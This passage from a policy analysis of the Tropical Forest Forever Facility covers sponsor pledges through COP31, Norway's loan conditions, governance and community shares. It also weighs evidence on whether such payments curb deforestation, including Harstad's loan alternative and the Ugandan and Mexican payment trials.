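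Jaquier had called raising $100 billion "very doable" over time, and thought a green or sustainable label would help. The investors in Rotterdam generally advised against formal green certification because of its cost. Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management told Sustainable Investor that the amount of sponsor capital was the biggest unknown, and that the capital structure, ratings, maturities and spreads were unconfirmed.

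More than 70 percent of the survey's respondents wanted the fund to avoid investments linked to deforestation. Oil and gas are harder to exclude. Sustainable Investor reported in November 2025 that the fund would exclude coal, peat, oil and gas, but Christine Wortmann of WWF Netherlands was still pressing in Rotterdam for it to exclude oil and gas. The fund could easily refuse an oil company's bonds, but it would have more trouble with the bonds of a government that depends on oil revenue, since that government can spend the money on anything. Excluding such governments would leave fewer bonds to choose from, and each tenth of a percentage point lost in yield would cost $125 million a year.

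The legal form of the senior bonds is also open. Innpact told bidders that the fund might issue them directly, so that buyers relied on its general ability to pay, or through subsidiaries that pledged particular assets as security, depending on which made borrowing cheaper. The fund might also eventually buy shares, which would add a risk that none of the published simulations covered. Innpact offered the term sheet, which sets out the fund's planned terms, only to vetted bidders who agreed to keep it confidential.

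## Pledges, conditions and control since the launch

Sponsors have had to decide how much to lend while the investment fund's terms were still changing, and most have attached conditions. By the launch in November 2025, they had announced just over $5.5 billion. Germany then pledged $1.17 billion, as reddmonitor reports, bringing the total to about $6.7 billion by the end of COP30.

Over the next nine months the facility received almost no new pledges. Luxembourg promised €50 million and the Nature Conservancy, a US conservation charity, $5 million. Many people expected Britain to announce a £400 million loan in late June 2026, but the prime minister resigned that week and the announcement never came. A newsletter on the scheme, Plans for the Planet's *First TFFF pledges since COP30 but the UK keeps things interesting*, repeats two explanations from the British press. One is that the finance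 minister had blocked the loan to save money, and the other is that officials had not finished the paperwork.

Britain announced the loan on 3 September, the World Resources Institute reported in *STATEMENT* (2026). The Netherlands followed in late October with $500 million, according to O Dia's *Holanda anuncia US$ 500 milhões em fundo florestal criado pelo Brasil* (2026). Hopes were high for a forest leaders' meeting on 11 November at COP31, the 2026 UN climate summit in Antalya, but it brought only $88 million in new money, all from foundations, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). Four days later Canada promised up to C$560 million. Norway's climate minister, Sigrun Aasland, then put the total at about $8.4 billion in a written answer published by Energi og Klima, a Norwegian climate site.

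| Sponsor | Announced | Amount, in billions of US dollars | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | September 2025 | 1.00 | No conditions announced |
| Indonesia | By the launch, November 2025 | 1.00 | After Brazil contributes |
| Norway | Launch | Up to 3.00 | Four conditions; paid out gradually until 2035 |
| France | Launch | Up to 0.58 | By 2030, with conditions |
| Germany | COP30, November 2025 | 1.17 | Payment period undecided |
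| Luxembourg | June 2026 | 0.06 | 2026 to 2030 |
| Britain | September 2026 | 0.53 | Loan |
| Netherlands | October 2026 | 0.50 | Over ten years |
| Foundations | November 2025 to November 2026 | 0.10 | |
| Canada | November 2026 | Up to 0.40 | Over four years |

These amounts total a little over $8.3 billion, and exchange rates probably explain the small difference from Aasland's figure. No further pledges came at the end of the summit. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) counted only two newly announced contributions to the Facility in its 24 November review of the results.

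### Why the gap is larger than the published total suggests

Norway's loan is more than a third of the $8.4 billion, and the Norwegian government lists four conditions for it. Sponsor countries must mobilise at least $10 billion by the end of 2026. Norway must not provide more than 20 percent of the total. The financial model must be sustainable, with an acceptable risk for the loan. Norway's parliament must approve the loan.

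The first two conditions do not fit the headline figure of $3 billion, because 20 percent of $10 billion is only $2 billion. For Norway to lend the full $3 billion under its 20 percent cap, the total would have to reach $15 billion, with $12 billion from others. In his launch speech, *Statement by the Prime Minister* (Støre, 2025), the Norwegian prime minister set out the cap and called it a consequence of the $10 billion minimum. At COP31 Støre repeated that Norway would contribute up to 20 percent. Jornal de Brasília's *COP31* (2026) reported this as a commitment to 20 percent of the $10 billion target.

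The published totals nevertheless count Norway at $3 billion. Both the $6.8 billion that Norway's government reported in June and the $8.4 billion add up only with the full amount. Other sponsors had pledged about $5.4 billion by mid-November. They need to reach $8 billion before Norway's $2 billion can complete the $10 billion, so the gap was about $2.6 billion, not the $1.6 billion that the published total implies.

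Norway appears to have softened this condition once already. A Bloomberg report from the launch, carried by The Spokesman-Review, said that the scheme had to secure at least $9.8 billion from other donors. In the Norwegian government's press release (2025), the requirement is now $10 billion in total. According to a note at the bottom, officials edited that line on 10 November 2025, four days after publication. If Bloomberg reported the original wording correctly, the edit reduced the amount required from other donors by $1.8 billion.

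The June list is slightly stricter because it specifies money from sponsor countries, which would exclude about $100 million from foundations. The published conditions also don't explain what "mobilised" means. It could cover only signed loans, or it could include pledges that are themselves conditional.

The other two conditions are further reasons for Norway to wait. Støre said at the launch that the risk to sponsors should not increase as the designers refined the model. A year later, Aasland said that Norway was still working to clarify the risk. Parliament has authorised the government to sign a loan agreement once the conditions are met, but the government must then ask parliament for the money.

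Norwegian politicians also have to consider that the loan could take money from existing forest work. Development Today, a news outlet on aid, reports that half of the loan, or up to 1.5 billion kroner a year, would come from the country's rainforest aid programme, which has an annual budget of 4 billion. Unless Norway raised that budget, more than a third of it could go to a fund that has not yet paid anyone.

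### Pledges that wait for each other

A government that lends first risks becoming the main lender to a very small fund, which would spend much of its income on staff and auditors and have little left for forests. A threshold reduces this risk by letting the government promise the money now but hand it over only if enough others join. The cap also limits its exposure, since a sponsor that provides a fifth of the capital should bear about a fifth of the losses.

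Conditions like these also make the last pledges more valuable. If other governments find the missing $2.6 billion, they also release $2 billion from Norway, or about 77 cents for each dollar they add. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney announces Canada's landmark contribution* (2026), one purpose of the Canadian money is to help meet the fundraising targets "in order to launch operations".

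The timing suggests the deadline had some effect. Sponsors pledged about $60 million in the nine months after COP30 and about $1.5 billion between early September and mid-November. Other events in those weeks may also have encouraged pledges. The UN held its biodiversity conference and its climate summit, and Brazilian voters re-elected President Lula, which removed the risk that a new government would drop the scheme.

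Pledges that depend on one another can also fail together. Indonesia's $1 billion pledge looked unconditional at the launch, but at COP31 its representatives said that they would invest once "Brazil moves forward with its own contribution", and that they had been waiting for Lula's re-election. If Brazil held back until it knew whether Norway would lend, all three countries would be waiting on one another.

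If the facility has not raised $10 billion by the deadline and Norway withdraws, the total would fall from $8.4 billion to $5.4 billion. If Brazil then delayed its contribution, Indonesia would delay too, leaving $3.4 billion, much of it from Germany and France. With four private dollars for each sponsor dollar, that would support a $17 billion fund. On the October 2025 assumptions, the fund would pay out about $270 million a year, or 27 cents a hectare across a billion hectares. Some of the remaining sponsors might well decide that this was not worth the trouble.

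Under the 20 percent cap, Norway can lend at most a quarter of what everyone else lends, so smaller losses would also lower its maximum. If Indonesia dropped out, that maximum would fall by $250 million.

Norway chose the deadline and could extend it. It has a strong interest in doing so, because it leads the scheme with Brazil, and Støre spoke at COP31 of reaching $10 billion and then raising more "through next year". But parliament authorised a loan on the announced conditions, and a government that relaxed them would probably have to justify the change to parliament. Sponsors could avoid some of the waiting by signing agreements that all take effect on the same day. A fund that paid for AI restraint would need a similar arrangement if it relied on several treasuries.

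Other pledges have conditions that do not depend on anyone else. France asks for regular evaluation of the scheme, independent scientific analysis and transparency, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's forest fund faces a slow takeoff at COP30 despite initial support* (2025). When the Green Party asked in parliament, the German government could not say where its money would come from or over what period it would pay. The development minister had earlier said that Germany would buy a stake in the fund instead of lending to it, but reddmonitor reports that this is no longer certain.

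If pledges reached $10 billion, the fund would still hold less than that at first, because some countries would pay in installments. If Norway lends its $2 billion in equal parts over ten years, it will pay in $200 million a year. If the others also pay in equal parts, the Netherlands would pay $50 million a year, Canada about $100 million and Luxembourg about $11 million. These four countries have pledged nearly $3 billion in total and would provide about $360 million in the first year. Germany, Britain, Brazil and Indonesia could pay faster, but unless they do, the fund will take years to reach $50 billion, and the forest payments will grow just as slowly.

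Private investors have so far expressed support but committed no money. In June 2026, twelve institutional investors, including PIMCO, Robeco and Schroders, published a letter endorsing the Facility, but they did not commit to buying its bonds, which the fund has yet to issue. Brazil's finance minister said the same month that China had given a "stronger, firmer indication" that it was comfortable with the model, but China had announced no contribution by the end of COP31.

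### Who controls the scheme

The Facility set up its governing bodies while it was raising money. By April 2026, it had an interim board co-chaired by Brazil and Norway, according to Plans for the Planet's *The TFFF at six months*. On 22 July, the seven governments on that board adopted the Charter, the Facility's founding document.

The Charter provides for equal numbers of sponsor countries and forest countries on the board, which can have up to 12 members for now and up to 18 later. Four of the current seven members (Norway, Germany, France and the Netherlands) are sponsors, and three (Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of Congo) are forest countries. TFFF says that new members will be added with the aim of restoring equal numbers.

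Some sponsors are also forest countries. Brazil and Indonesia have together promised $2 billion, nearly a quarter of the published total. As lenders they have reason to want a cautious fund that repays them, but as forest countries they have reason to want large payments and small deductions. The Democratic Republic of Congo is the only current member that would receive money without having promised any. On a full board of 18, up to 74 eligible countries would share nine seats, while fewer than ten sponsors have no tropical forest programmes of their own to fund.

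The equal split of seats between sponsors and forest countries matters most for the Operations Manual, which is meant to settle questions the payment formula leaves open, such as how the 200-hectare deduction applies and what canopy counts as forest. Every forest country would gain from looser rules. Sponsors should be able to resist this with half the seats, but they could not tighten the rules alone.

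As trustee, the World Bank holds the Facility's money and passes it on to countries. It also hosts the secretariat for now. Germany released €20 million in August 2026 for the first administrative costs. The secretariat is to start under an acting administrator while the board looks for a chief executive.

The investment fund will be based in Luxembourg. A separate transitional committee accepted the country's offer in June. Plans for the Planet reports that the fund is to be a reserved alternative investment fund, a Luxembourg fund type for professional investors. It would pay no corporate income tax, only a yearly tax of 0.01 percent of its net assets. The newsletter estimates this tax at $5 million a year for a $50 billion fund, and Luxembourg has promised to reinvest the revenue in the scheme from 2030.

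Forest countries have an equal vote on the Facility's board, but how much they are paid will depend just as much on what the separate investment fund buys and how much risk it takes. In early November 2026, negotiators were still discussing what the fund may invest in and how to monitor and penalise degradation, according to *Fondo para proteger los bosques tropicales cumple un año* (Koop, 2026).

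Under the Charter, the Facility enters its operational phase when the board judges it mature enough, for example once the Manual is adopted and the investment fund exists. Koop expects it to begin operating in 2027 and to make no payments before 2028. Mauricio Voivodic, who heads WWF in Brazil, told Koop that the scheme had started with known weaknesses, and that waiting to fix them all would have risked losing many years. This is a reasonable defence of launching early, but it is less help to a finance ministry that must decide whether to join before it knows the rules, or to a sponsor that wants to know its risk.

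Some members are already pressing for rules that would suit them. At COP31 Indonesia asked the Facility to recognise national forest monitoring systems. Carbon Brief reports that Indonesia has threatened to imprison people who download its forest data without permission. Outside researchers could hardly check a country's reported clearing under those conditions, and Indonesia has a seat on the board that will decide on the request.

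### The fifth for Indigenous peoples and local communities

The minimum share of 20 percent comes to 80 cents of every $4, so communities receive modest sums while the fund is small. If a $50 billion fund paid out $800 million a year, communities in all the participating countries would share at least $160 million.

Their share also depends on what other people do to the forest. The country in the earlier example would owe its communities $80 million in a year without losses, but only $61.2 million after the clearing and fire, even if none of the damage was on their land. If the country exceeded the 0.5 percent limit, the communities would get nothing.

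Much of the argument is about who pays communities their share. The Facility pays the government, which passes on the communities' part, so a community in conflict with its government over land would depend on that government for its income. Greenpeace International (2025) named a direct financing mechanism among the points that the designers needed to settle that year. *Brazil's forest finance plan takes shape ahead of COP30* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025) later described direct access for communities as one of the additions in Concept Note 3.0. In November 2026, Koop still listed how communities would receive their share among the rules under negotiation.

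Some of the organisations concerned chose to work on the design. The Global Alliance of Territorial Communities, a network of Indigenous and local community organisations from tropical forest regions, lobbied the Brazilian government during the drafting and published a statement on the results in September 2025. Earlier that year, its executive secretary, Juan Carlos Jintiach, and Brazil's minister of Indigenous peoples, Sonia Guajajara, wrote an article headlined "Indigenous forest peoples can finally control nature finance". Brazil's National Council of Extractive Populations, which represents people who make their living from rubber, nuts and other forest products, endorsed the scheme during COP30 as innovative and promising.

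The Charter creates an advisory council for Indigenous peoples and local communities, whose chair may attend board meetings but not take part in decisions. Until the council exists, an interim working group advises the board. The communities can therefore argue about how governments should deliver the 20 percent, but they have no vote on it, unlike the governments that will hold the money.

The day after the launch, Global Forest Coalition said in *Tropical Forest Fund Fails its First Test as Belém Climate Conference Begins* (2025) that 160 civil society and Indigenous organisations had rejected the Facility's premise. They called it colonialistic and said it put profits first and ignored the causes of deforestation. Opposition was prominent in the demonstrations in Belém, and Global Forest Coalition now counts 205 organisations behind a statement rejecting the Facility and defending forest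 rights.

A larger share or a direct payment channel would not win these groups over, because they object to any financing of forests through private investors and the debt of poorer countries. The number of signatures does not show how many forest communities agree with them, since an organisation may represent a handful of people or a whole region. The Global Alliance cannot speak for every community either. Its members and the signatories both worry that governments may not pass the money on. The board can address this in the Operations Manual by requiring payments straight to community funds and publishing what each fund receives.

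## Whether the payments would change what governments do

The Facility would pay national governments, but governments clear very little forest themselves. Ranchers, farmers, loggers and miners do most of it, some with a permit from a local official and many without one. The payments can save forest only if a government wants the money more than the cleared land and can change what these people do.

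### From the finance ministry to the forest

Governments differ in how much control they have over forest clearing. Harstad, in *The Conservation Multiplier*, argues that government policy largely determines the rate of clearing in the Brazilian Amazon. The drop in Brazil's forest losses in 2025, when the government tightened enforcement, fits that view. Uganda's government has few ways to stop landowners from cutting down trees. According to Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, about 70 percent of the country's forest is on private land, where owners clear plots to grow food and sell trees to timber and charcoal dealers. Some also keep trees as savings, to sell when they need money for expenses such as hospital bills.

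The money would go to finance ministries. Global Forest Coalition reports that Brazil's officials defended this choice in the 2024 concept note by citing cash-on-delivery aid, in which the donor pays for a measured result and the recipient decides how to achieve it. The payments would change what a government does only if its finance ministry responds to the incentive and gets other parts of the state to act.

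Suppose the country with 100 million hectares of forest, which clears 200,000 a year, halved its clearing. Its payment would rise by $40 million a year. Communities are due a fifth of that, which leaves the finance ministry $32 million. The ministry could give the forest agency any amount below $32 million a year to achieve the reduction and still come out ahead. If it cared only about its own budget, it would therefore count the loss from clearing one more hectare as about $384 instead of $480.

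Other officials may ignore the deduction for clearing. A provincial governor who licenses a plantation gets the jobs, the fees and the gratitude of its owners, while the deduction reduces the national treasury's income. A government could deal with this by giving a smaller share of its forest payment to provinces that clear more. India already divides part of its tax revenue among its states according to forest cover.

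Enforcement is the quickest way to use the money to keep forest standing. The government hires inspectors, acts on satellite alerts, fines offenders and seizes their equipment. Enforcement works badly where courts let fines go unpaid or inspectors take bribes, and a new president can undo it by cutting the enforcement agency's budget.

Protected areas are harder to reverse because a government usually has to change the law to abolish one. But ministers meet the least resistance when they protect land that nobody wants, and protecting that land prevents little clearing.

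Credit rules cost the treasury almost nothing. Since 2008, Brazil has required farmers in the Amazon to show that they comply with land and environmental rules before getting rural credit. This puts pressure on a soy grower who needs a loan for seed, but not on a speculator with cash or a family clearing a hectare for cassava.

A government can also pay the people who own or use the forest. Costa Rica has done so since 1997, mostly out of a tax on fuel. But the Facility pays $4 a hectare, and owners in the Ugandan trial received $28 a hectare each year. At that rate, the example country's $306 million would cover about 11 million hectares, or 11 percent of its forest. The government would have to pick the hectares most at risk and know who owns them, and ownership is often disputed. *Critical gaps remain in flagship forest fund* (Ifwanga, 2025), published by the campaign group Fern, lists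 corruption, power imbalances and unclear land tenure among the root causes of deforestation that the Facility does not address.

Plans for the Planet summarises a 2026 commentary in which Mendham and colleagues propose making part of the payment conditional on changes such as tenure reform and shared management of forests. This might repair the weakest part of the chain, but it would bring back the kind of donor conditions that cash-on-delivery aid is meant to avoid.

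Extra money can also lead to more clearing. Daran and Nedoncelle (2025), in *The deforestation effect of climate aid*, matched the locations of climate aid projects in Africa with forest loss from 2001 to 2021. They estimate that each additional $1 million of aid caused 94 hectares of additional deforestation. Donors were paying for projects, so recipients lost no aid when trees fell. Under the Facility, clearing 94 hectares would cost a government $37,600 in deductions that year. That is less than 4 percent of $1 million, so a government could spend its forest payment on roads that open up the forest and lose only a small part of the payment to deductions.

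### What cleared land is worth to a government

At the full rate of $4, clearing one more hectare would cost a government about $480. Estimates of what the cleared hectare earns vary more than twentyfold. *Conservation by Lending*, a set of slides by the economists Harstad and Storesletten, puts the gain from clearing at $369 a hectare, which the owner receives once in their model. Brazil's officials gave a rough figure of $400 a year for soy, which is worth $8,000 today at a 5 percent discount rate.

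The table compares both figures with the government's loss, at the full rate and at three rates that a $50 billion fund might pay on 675 million hectares. The $2 rate is based on the February 2025 spread, the $1.19 rate on the October 2025 payout, and the 28-cent rate on the middle of Matthey's range.

| Rate per hectare | Cost to the government of one more cleared hectare | As a share of a $369 gain | As a share of an $8,000 gain |
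|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $480 | 130% | 6% |
| $2.00 | $240 | 65% | 3% |
| $1.19 | $143 | 39% | 1.8% |
| $0.28 | $34 | 9% | 0.4% |

A government does not receive the farmer's profit from clearing forest, only some tax and perhaps some votes for its party. The percentages in the table are the share of the gain that a government must value before it prefers clearing. On land worth $369, the full rate would exceed the whole gain, and $1.19 would still deter a government that valued only its tax revenue, if taxes took less than 39 percent of the gain. On good soy land, a government that valued just 6 percent of the profit would let the farmer clear, even at the full rate. At $1.19, less than 2 percent would be enough.

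The forest payments compare better with soy if the government is impatient, because the deduction from them comes almost at once while the soy income arrives over decades. Harstad and Storesletten assume that a government values next year's money at 85 percent of this year's. The soy income is then worth about $2,270 today and the lost forest payments about $423, or 19 percent as much. Three-year averaging would reduce this advantage.

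These figures suggest that the payment could matter on poor pasture and at the remote edge of a forest, where land is cheap and the government has little at stake. It could not compete with soy for a government that wants more soy. Both land values are rough, and the $369 is only an input to a model. Land prices also vary greatly between districts and rise near new roads.

### Harstad's case for lending instead

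The main argument of Harstad's August 2025 paper is that a payment worth more than the land may still fail if the minister who decides expects to be out of office when it arrives. An incumbent who has an even chance of losing the next election, and who cares only about money that his or her own side will spend, counts later payments at half their value, while a logging company can pay now.

Harstad and Storesletten quote the economist Paul Collier on the Democratic Republic of Congo, where ministers in a transitional government knew they had about three years in office. They signed many contracts on terms very generous to extraction companies, in return for signing bonuses. The country is now a member of the Facility's interim board.

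Lobbyists for clearing have another advantage, which Harstad (2022) calls a fundamental asymmetry in *The Conservation Multiplier*, a set of slides on the published theory. Someone who wants the forest cut has to win over one government once, while someone who wants it to stand has to pay in every period. At the full rate, a company that wanted to clear 10,000 hectares would have to make clearing worth more than $4.8 million to a single government, but the Facility would have to persuade that government and every later one.

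A government's choices also depend on what it expects later governments to do. If ministers think their successors will clear the forest anyway, they gain little by sparing it. Harstad therefore says in Stanford GSB's *How to Convince a Country Not to Chop Down Its Rainforest* that policymakers underestimate how important it is for future compensation to be credible. Because the Facility's payments depend on bond yields and new lenders, Harstad expects forest governments to discount them further.

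The August paper also objects to the investment fund itself, because donors willing to give money for forests must also take on market risk, and because people who are good at managing bonds are rarely good at monitoring trees. Harstad would have governments pay for conservation directly. The paper also criticises the plan to raise 80 percent of the fund from private investors, on the ground that governments are more willing to make sacrifices for a public good. This criticism seems mistaken, because the bondholders would accept a low interest rate in return for the protection of the sponsors' capital, so the scheme does not need them to be generous.

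Harstad's main alternative is a forest-linked loan (FLL). A country would get the money up front and repay it, with high interest, only if its rate of forest loss passed a threshold such as 0.1 or 0.2 percent. Whichever government was then in office would have to repay the loan, even a government that had opposed it.

Countries have already issued bonds with a similar clause, known as sovereign sustainability-linked bonds. Chile issued one in 2022, and Thailand and Slovenia have followed, as Harstad notes in Eco-Business' *How (not) to conserve tropical forests* (2026). Uruguay's bond, also issued in 2022, has a 12-year term and an interest rate of 5.75 percent. The rate falls by 0.15 percentage points if the country's forest cover reaches 103 percent of the 2012 level, and rises by the same amount if cover drops below the 2012 level. Uruguay raised $1.5 billion, according to Harstad and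 Storesletten, so the higher rate would cost it $2.25 million a year, whether it lost a few hectares too many or a tenth of its forest. Harstad wants larger rewards and penalties that grow with the amount of forest cleared, much longer terms, and donor governments as the main lenders.

Harstad estimates that loans would cost donors 20 to 32 percent as much as grants, and so protect three to five times as much forest per dollar. The estimate comes from a model in the paper's appendix, and the slides with Storesletten present a closely related one. In the slides' model, a government chooses what fraction of its forest to clear each period. It earns farm income from clearing and gets some benefit from the trees left standing. A donor can offer a yearly payment or a loan that falls due if the government clears too much.

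A loan and yearly payments would cost the donor the same if one party stayed in power forever and the donor always kept its word. In the model, elections make the loan cheaper. The party in power gains more from clearing than the country as a whole does, because it can divert some of the revenue. Harstad and Storesletten put this extra gain at about 15 percent of the land's value, or $55 of the $369. Each party wants to stop its rival from collecting that money later. A loan that the rival would have to repay does this, so the party in power accepts it for a smaller sum. With yearly payments, the donor has to compensate each government in turn for its chance to clear.

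The saving depends on how often governments change. If p is the probability that the ruling party stays in power, each extra dollar of loan saves the donor (1 − p) ÷ 0.85p dollars of other payments. That is $1.18 if the party has a 50 percent chance of staying, 29 cents if it has an 80 percent chance, and nothing if it is certain to stay. Turnover therefore accounts for much of Harstad's estimate, and loans would save donors much less in a country where one party is firmly in control.

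Forest governments have good reason to dislike these loans, since a wave of illegal clearing could leave a poor country owing hundreds of millions of dollars. Harstad replies that a lender who might be repaid can afford to offer more money at the start, which would compensate the country for the risk. This works on average, but the bill could still come due during a recession, when the country would struggle to pay it.

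The country might also default. Harstad would give the loans seniority, so that a government could not skip them while paying its other lenders. In the appendix's model, which allows for default, forest-linked loans displace some private lending to the country, which makes them more expensive but still cheaper than grants. A rich country might not insist on repayment from a poor one that had let its farmers clear land.

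Donors would also have to give the money away, because forest-linked loans would be repaid only if the policy failed. At a 5 percent discount rate, paying the currently estimated $2.7 billion a year forever is worth $54 billion today. If Harstad's ratio held for the Facility, loans of about $11 billion to $17 billion would have the same effect. That is less than the $25 billion that sponsors are being asked to lend, but the sponsors expect to be repaid. Harstad's proposal depends on governments giving money, and Lay designed the original scheme because he thought they would never give enough.

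Brazil's officials do not appear to have answered Harstad in public. Concept Note 3.0 came out the same month and kept the payments as grants. Aquino and Espejo, who defended the scheme a month later, treat the money as payment for services forests provide. A country that thinks the world owes it this money is unlikely to accept a loan instead.

By June 2026, Harstad's main fear was that the Facility would raise its money, fail to save forests, and discourage rich countries from paying for conservation at all.

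### Why pay for a forest that is still standing?

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad, working paper 2013, journal article 2016) identifies a problem that affects any payment for conservation. A rich country that wants a rainforest to exist already has what it wants while the owner leaves the trees alone, so it would rather pay later than now. Someone who wants a car, by contrast, has to buy it to enjoy it.

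In the model, a buyer decides each year whether to buy a forest, and if it does not, the owner decides whether to cut the forest down. If the owner were sure that the buyer would pay next year, it would wait. The buyer would then see the forest standing and keep its money. If the owner were sure that the buyer would never pay, it would cut, and a buyer who knew this would hurry to pay. Neither certainty can last, and Harstad shows that in the stable outcome, each year the buyer pays with some probability and the owner cuts with some probability.

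Suppose cutting is worth 100 to the owner, losing the forest would cost the buyer 500, the price is 200, and both sides value next year's money at 95 percent of this year's. The owner is willing to take a chance on waiting only if cutting now is worth the same as waiting a year. If b is the probability that the buyer pays, then:

100 = 0.95 × [200b + 100(1 − b)]

This gives b of about 5.3 percent a year. The buyer must likewise find it equally costly to pay 200 now or to risk waiting. If c is the probability that the owner cuts, then:

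200 = 500c + 0.95 × 200(1 − c)

This gives c of about 3.2 percent. Over time, the buyer gets the forest in about 63 percent of cases and the owner cuts it in the other 37 percent, even though the forest is worth five times as much to the buyer as cutting it is to the owner.

Harstad also works out a rental version, which is closer to the Facility's yearly payment. With the same numbers and a rent of 10 a year, the buyer would pay in about 53 percent of years, and the owner would have about a 3.2 percent chance of cutting in each unpaid year. The forest would have a roughly even chance of surviving 45 years, and it would never be permanently safe. If the owner can cut part of the forest, the same percentages describe a gradual loss. Longer rental contracts reduce the problem because they leave fewer gaps between contracts.

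The model also gives the owner a reason to build roads and logging capacity, because the owner's expected gain rises with the value of cutting. Making the forest more valuable to conservationists brings the owner nothing. Having more buyers makes the outcome worse, because each hopes that another will pay. In the version where buyers purchase the forest outright, the owner cuts 1.9 times as fast with ten identical buyers as with one, at the same price.

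Harstad mentions villagers in the Solomon Islands who agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from a conservation group. When little of the money came, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

The Facility would avoid most of this problem once it had its money. A sponsor would lend for 40 years and could not withhold a year's forest payment just because the forest looked safe. The rate would be the same for threatened and unthreatened hectares, so a government could not raise its payment by building a road into the forest, and would lose money if settlers cleared forest along it. Harstad and Storesletten say the contradiction arises when the payer cannot commit in advance. A fund with locked-in capital lets the payer do so.

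The problem would come back whenever someone had to decide whether to put in money, because each sponsor benefits from the forest whether or not it lends and can hope that others will fill the gap. The long wait for the first $10 billion looks a lot like Harstad's case of many buyers, although cost and financial risk are also enough to explain it. The problem would return when the bonds matured and the fund had to find new lenders. Because the bonds would last 10 to 30 years, Harstad's worry that investors will leave is much weaker for the first decade than later.

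Commitment does not help if the payment is too low. The model assumes that the price is higher than the owner's gain from cutting. On land that would earn $8,000 under soy, a government that wanted the soy would clear the forest simply because soy was worth more than the payment.

A promise to pay a variable amount is also weaker than a promise to pay a fixed $4 per hectare. At a 2025 meeting in Oslo, Harstad warned that disappointing early returns could destroy the confidence of donors and forest governments, according to Development Today. If countries decided after a few bad years that the payments would not come, they would go back to treating the forest as something to sell.

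### What happened when landholders were paid

No scheme has yet paid countries in the way the Facility would, so the best evidence comes from schemes that paid landholders. Jayachandran and colleagues ran a trial in 121 Ugandan villages with 1,099 forest owners. Public lotteries chose 60 of the villages. Owners there could sign up for two years of payments, from 2011 to 2013, if they enrolled all their primary forest and did not clear it. They received $28 a hectare at the end of each year, after spot checks by a local conservation group. A typical participant, with two hectares, could earn $56 a year, about 5 percent of the average household's income.

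The researchers compared satellite images sharp enough to show individual trees, taken before the programme and about a year and a half into it. Tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in villages with payments and by 9.1 percent in villages without them. The researchers found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby land, though they could not rule out more clearing elsewhere in the country.

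Only 32 percent of eligible owners joined. Most of the others had not heard of the programme or did not know what it was about, and some feared it was a trick to take their land. Without the payments, the participants would have cleared about as much forest as other owners, or somewhat more. The researchers calculated that if the owners least likely to clear had enrolled instead, the programme would have saved no forest and still paid everyone who joined.

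By the researchers' figures for carbon and costs, the programme therefore spent only about $260, including administration, for each hectare of clearing it prevented or delayed. The comparable estimate for the Facility was $1,300 to $9,100, depending on how much the payments reduced clearing. Much of the gap arises because Ugandan owners were cutting their trees fast, so many of the payments changed what owners did.

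A trial in Mexico tested one way to avoid paying for forest that owners would have kept anyway. Under the usual contract, owners can enrol the parcels they meant to keep and clear the rest. Izquierdo-Tort, Jayachandran and Saavedra randomly offered some owners in the state of Chiapas a contract that covered all their forest. These owners cleared 41 percent less than owners with the usual contract, according to *Redesigning payments for ecosystem services to increase cost-effectiveness* (2024). The cost of preventing a hectare of clearing dropped from about $2,100 to about $400, according to NBER's *Designing Cost-Effective Forest Conservation Programs* (2024). The trial was small, with 63 farmers over 2021 and 2022 (IPA, *Redesigning Payments for Ecosystem Services in Mexico to Increase Cost-Effectiveness*). The version published in *Nature Communications* reports a p-value of 0.01, which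 means that a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Like the Mexican full-enrolment contract, the Facility would count all eligible forest within a fixed boundary, so a government could not enrol its remote districts and leave out the ones it planned to clear. Only the rule on suspending payments protects the Cerrado and other dry forests outside the boundary, which are like the Mexican farmers' unenrolled parcels.

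Longer programmes also give some evidence that payments reduce clearing. *Sustained participation in a Payments for Ecosystem Services program reduces deforestation* (Charoud, Costedoat and colleagues, 2023) found that staying in a Mexican payment programme reduced clearing at an agricultural frontier. *Evaluation of the Permanence of Land Use Change*, a study of a Colombian scheme, reports that national programmes usually sign landholders up for about five years at a time and intend to renew the contracts indefinitely.

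### When the payments stop

Programmes that protect existing forest have to keep paying, according to the Colombian study, because they are needed only where landholders would earn more by clearing. Their designers therefore expect clearing to resume when the payments end. In Uganda, the researchers took their last images while owners could still lose payments. They had no direct data on what owners did afterwards, so they modelled three possibilities.

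| What owners do after the payments end | Value of the delayed emissions, per dollar of programme cost |
|---|---|
| Clear everything they had postponed at once | $0.80 |
| Clear 50% faster than other owners until they catch up, after four years | $2.40 |
| Return to their normal rate of clearing | $14.80 |

The trial's best-known result, a benefit 2.4 times the cost, is the middle case in a range that runs from a loss to a very large gain, and nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. *Evaluating Payments for Environmental Services*, a review of methods, describes a worse possibility. Landholders who could not afford to clear more land may save the payments and use them to clear it once their contract ends. Payments might also help people move into work that does not need cleared land, so in theory the lasting effect could be good or bad.

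A government might behave differently from a landowner after the Facility stopped paying. It could not clear 200,000 hectares overnight, and the laws and reserves it had created would stay in force until repealed. But if the payments had covered rangers' wages, the rangers might be gone within a year. A 2019 review, *Incentives for climate mitigation in the land use sector*, concluded that lasting benefits may depend on continuous funding, which is hard to maintain in government-run schemes.

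### From villages to states

A Ugandan owner who wanted the payment could leave the trees standing and keep neighbours off the land. A state has to protect forest through inspectors, judges, governors and banks, some of whom may profit from the clearing. But a state that acts can affect far more forest than any village scheme. Brazil's enforcement drive covered the whole Amazon, including landholders who would never have signed a contract.

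The Ugandan payment was seven times the Facility's $4 a hectare, but a participant with two hectares could lose at most $56 a year by clearing, while a state would lose $400 in the first year for a single hectare. The Facility's penalty therefore looks strong per hectare, but the total payment may be too small to get a president's attention. Plant-for-the-Planet estimates that Indonesia could receive up to $447 million a year, about 0.2 percent of what its government spends. A small forest country with few other sources of income would have much more reason to care.

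Village trials also provide little evidence about what happens when everyone takes part. The Ugandan programme was too small to affect the national price of timber or charcoal. If dozens of countries restricted clearing at once, the prices of beef, soy and timber would probably rise, making clearing more profitable in places that had not joined. Jayachandran and colleagues expected such effects if a programme like Uganda's grew.

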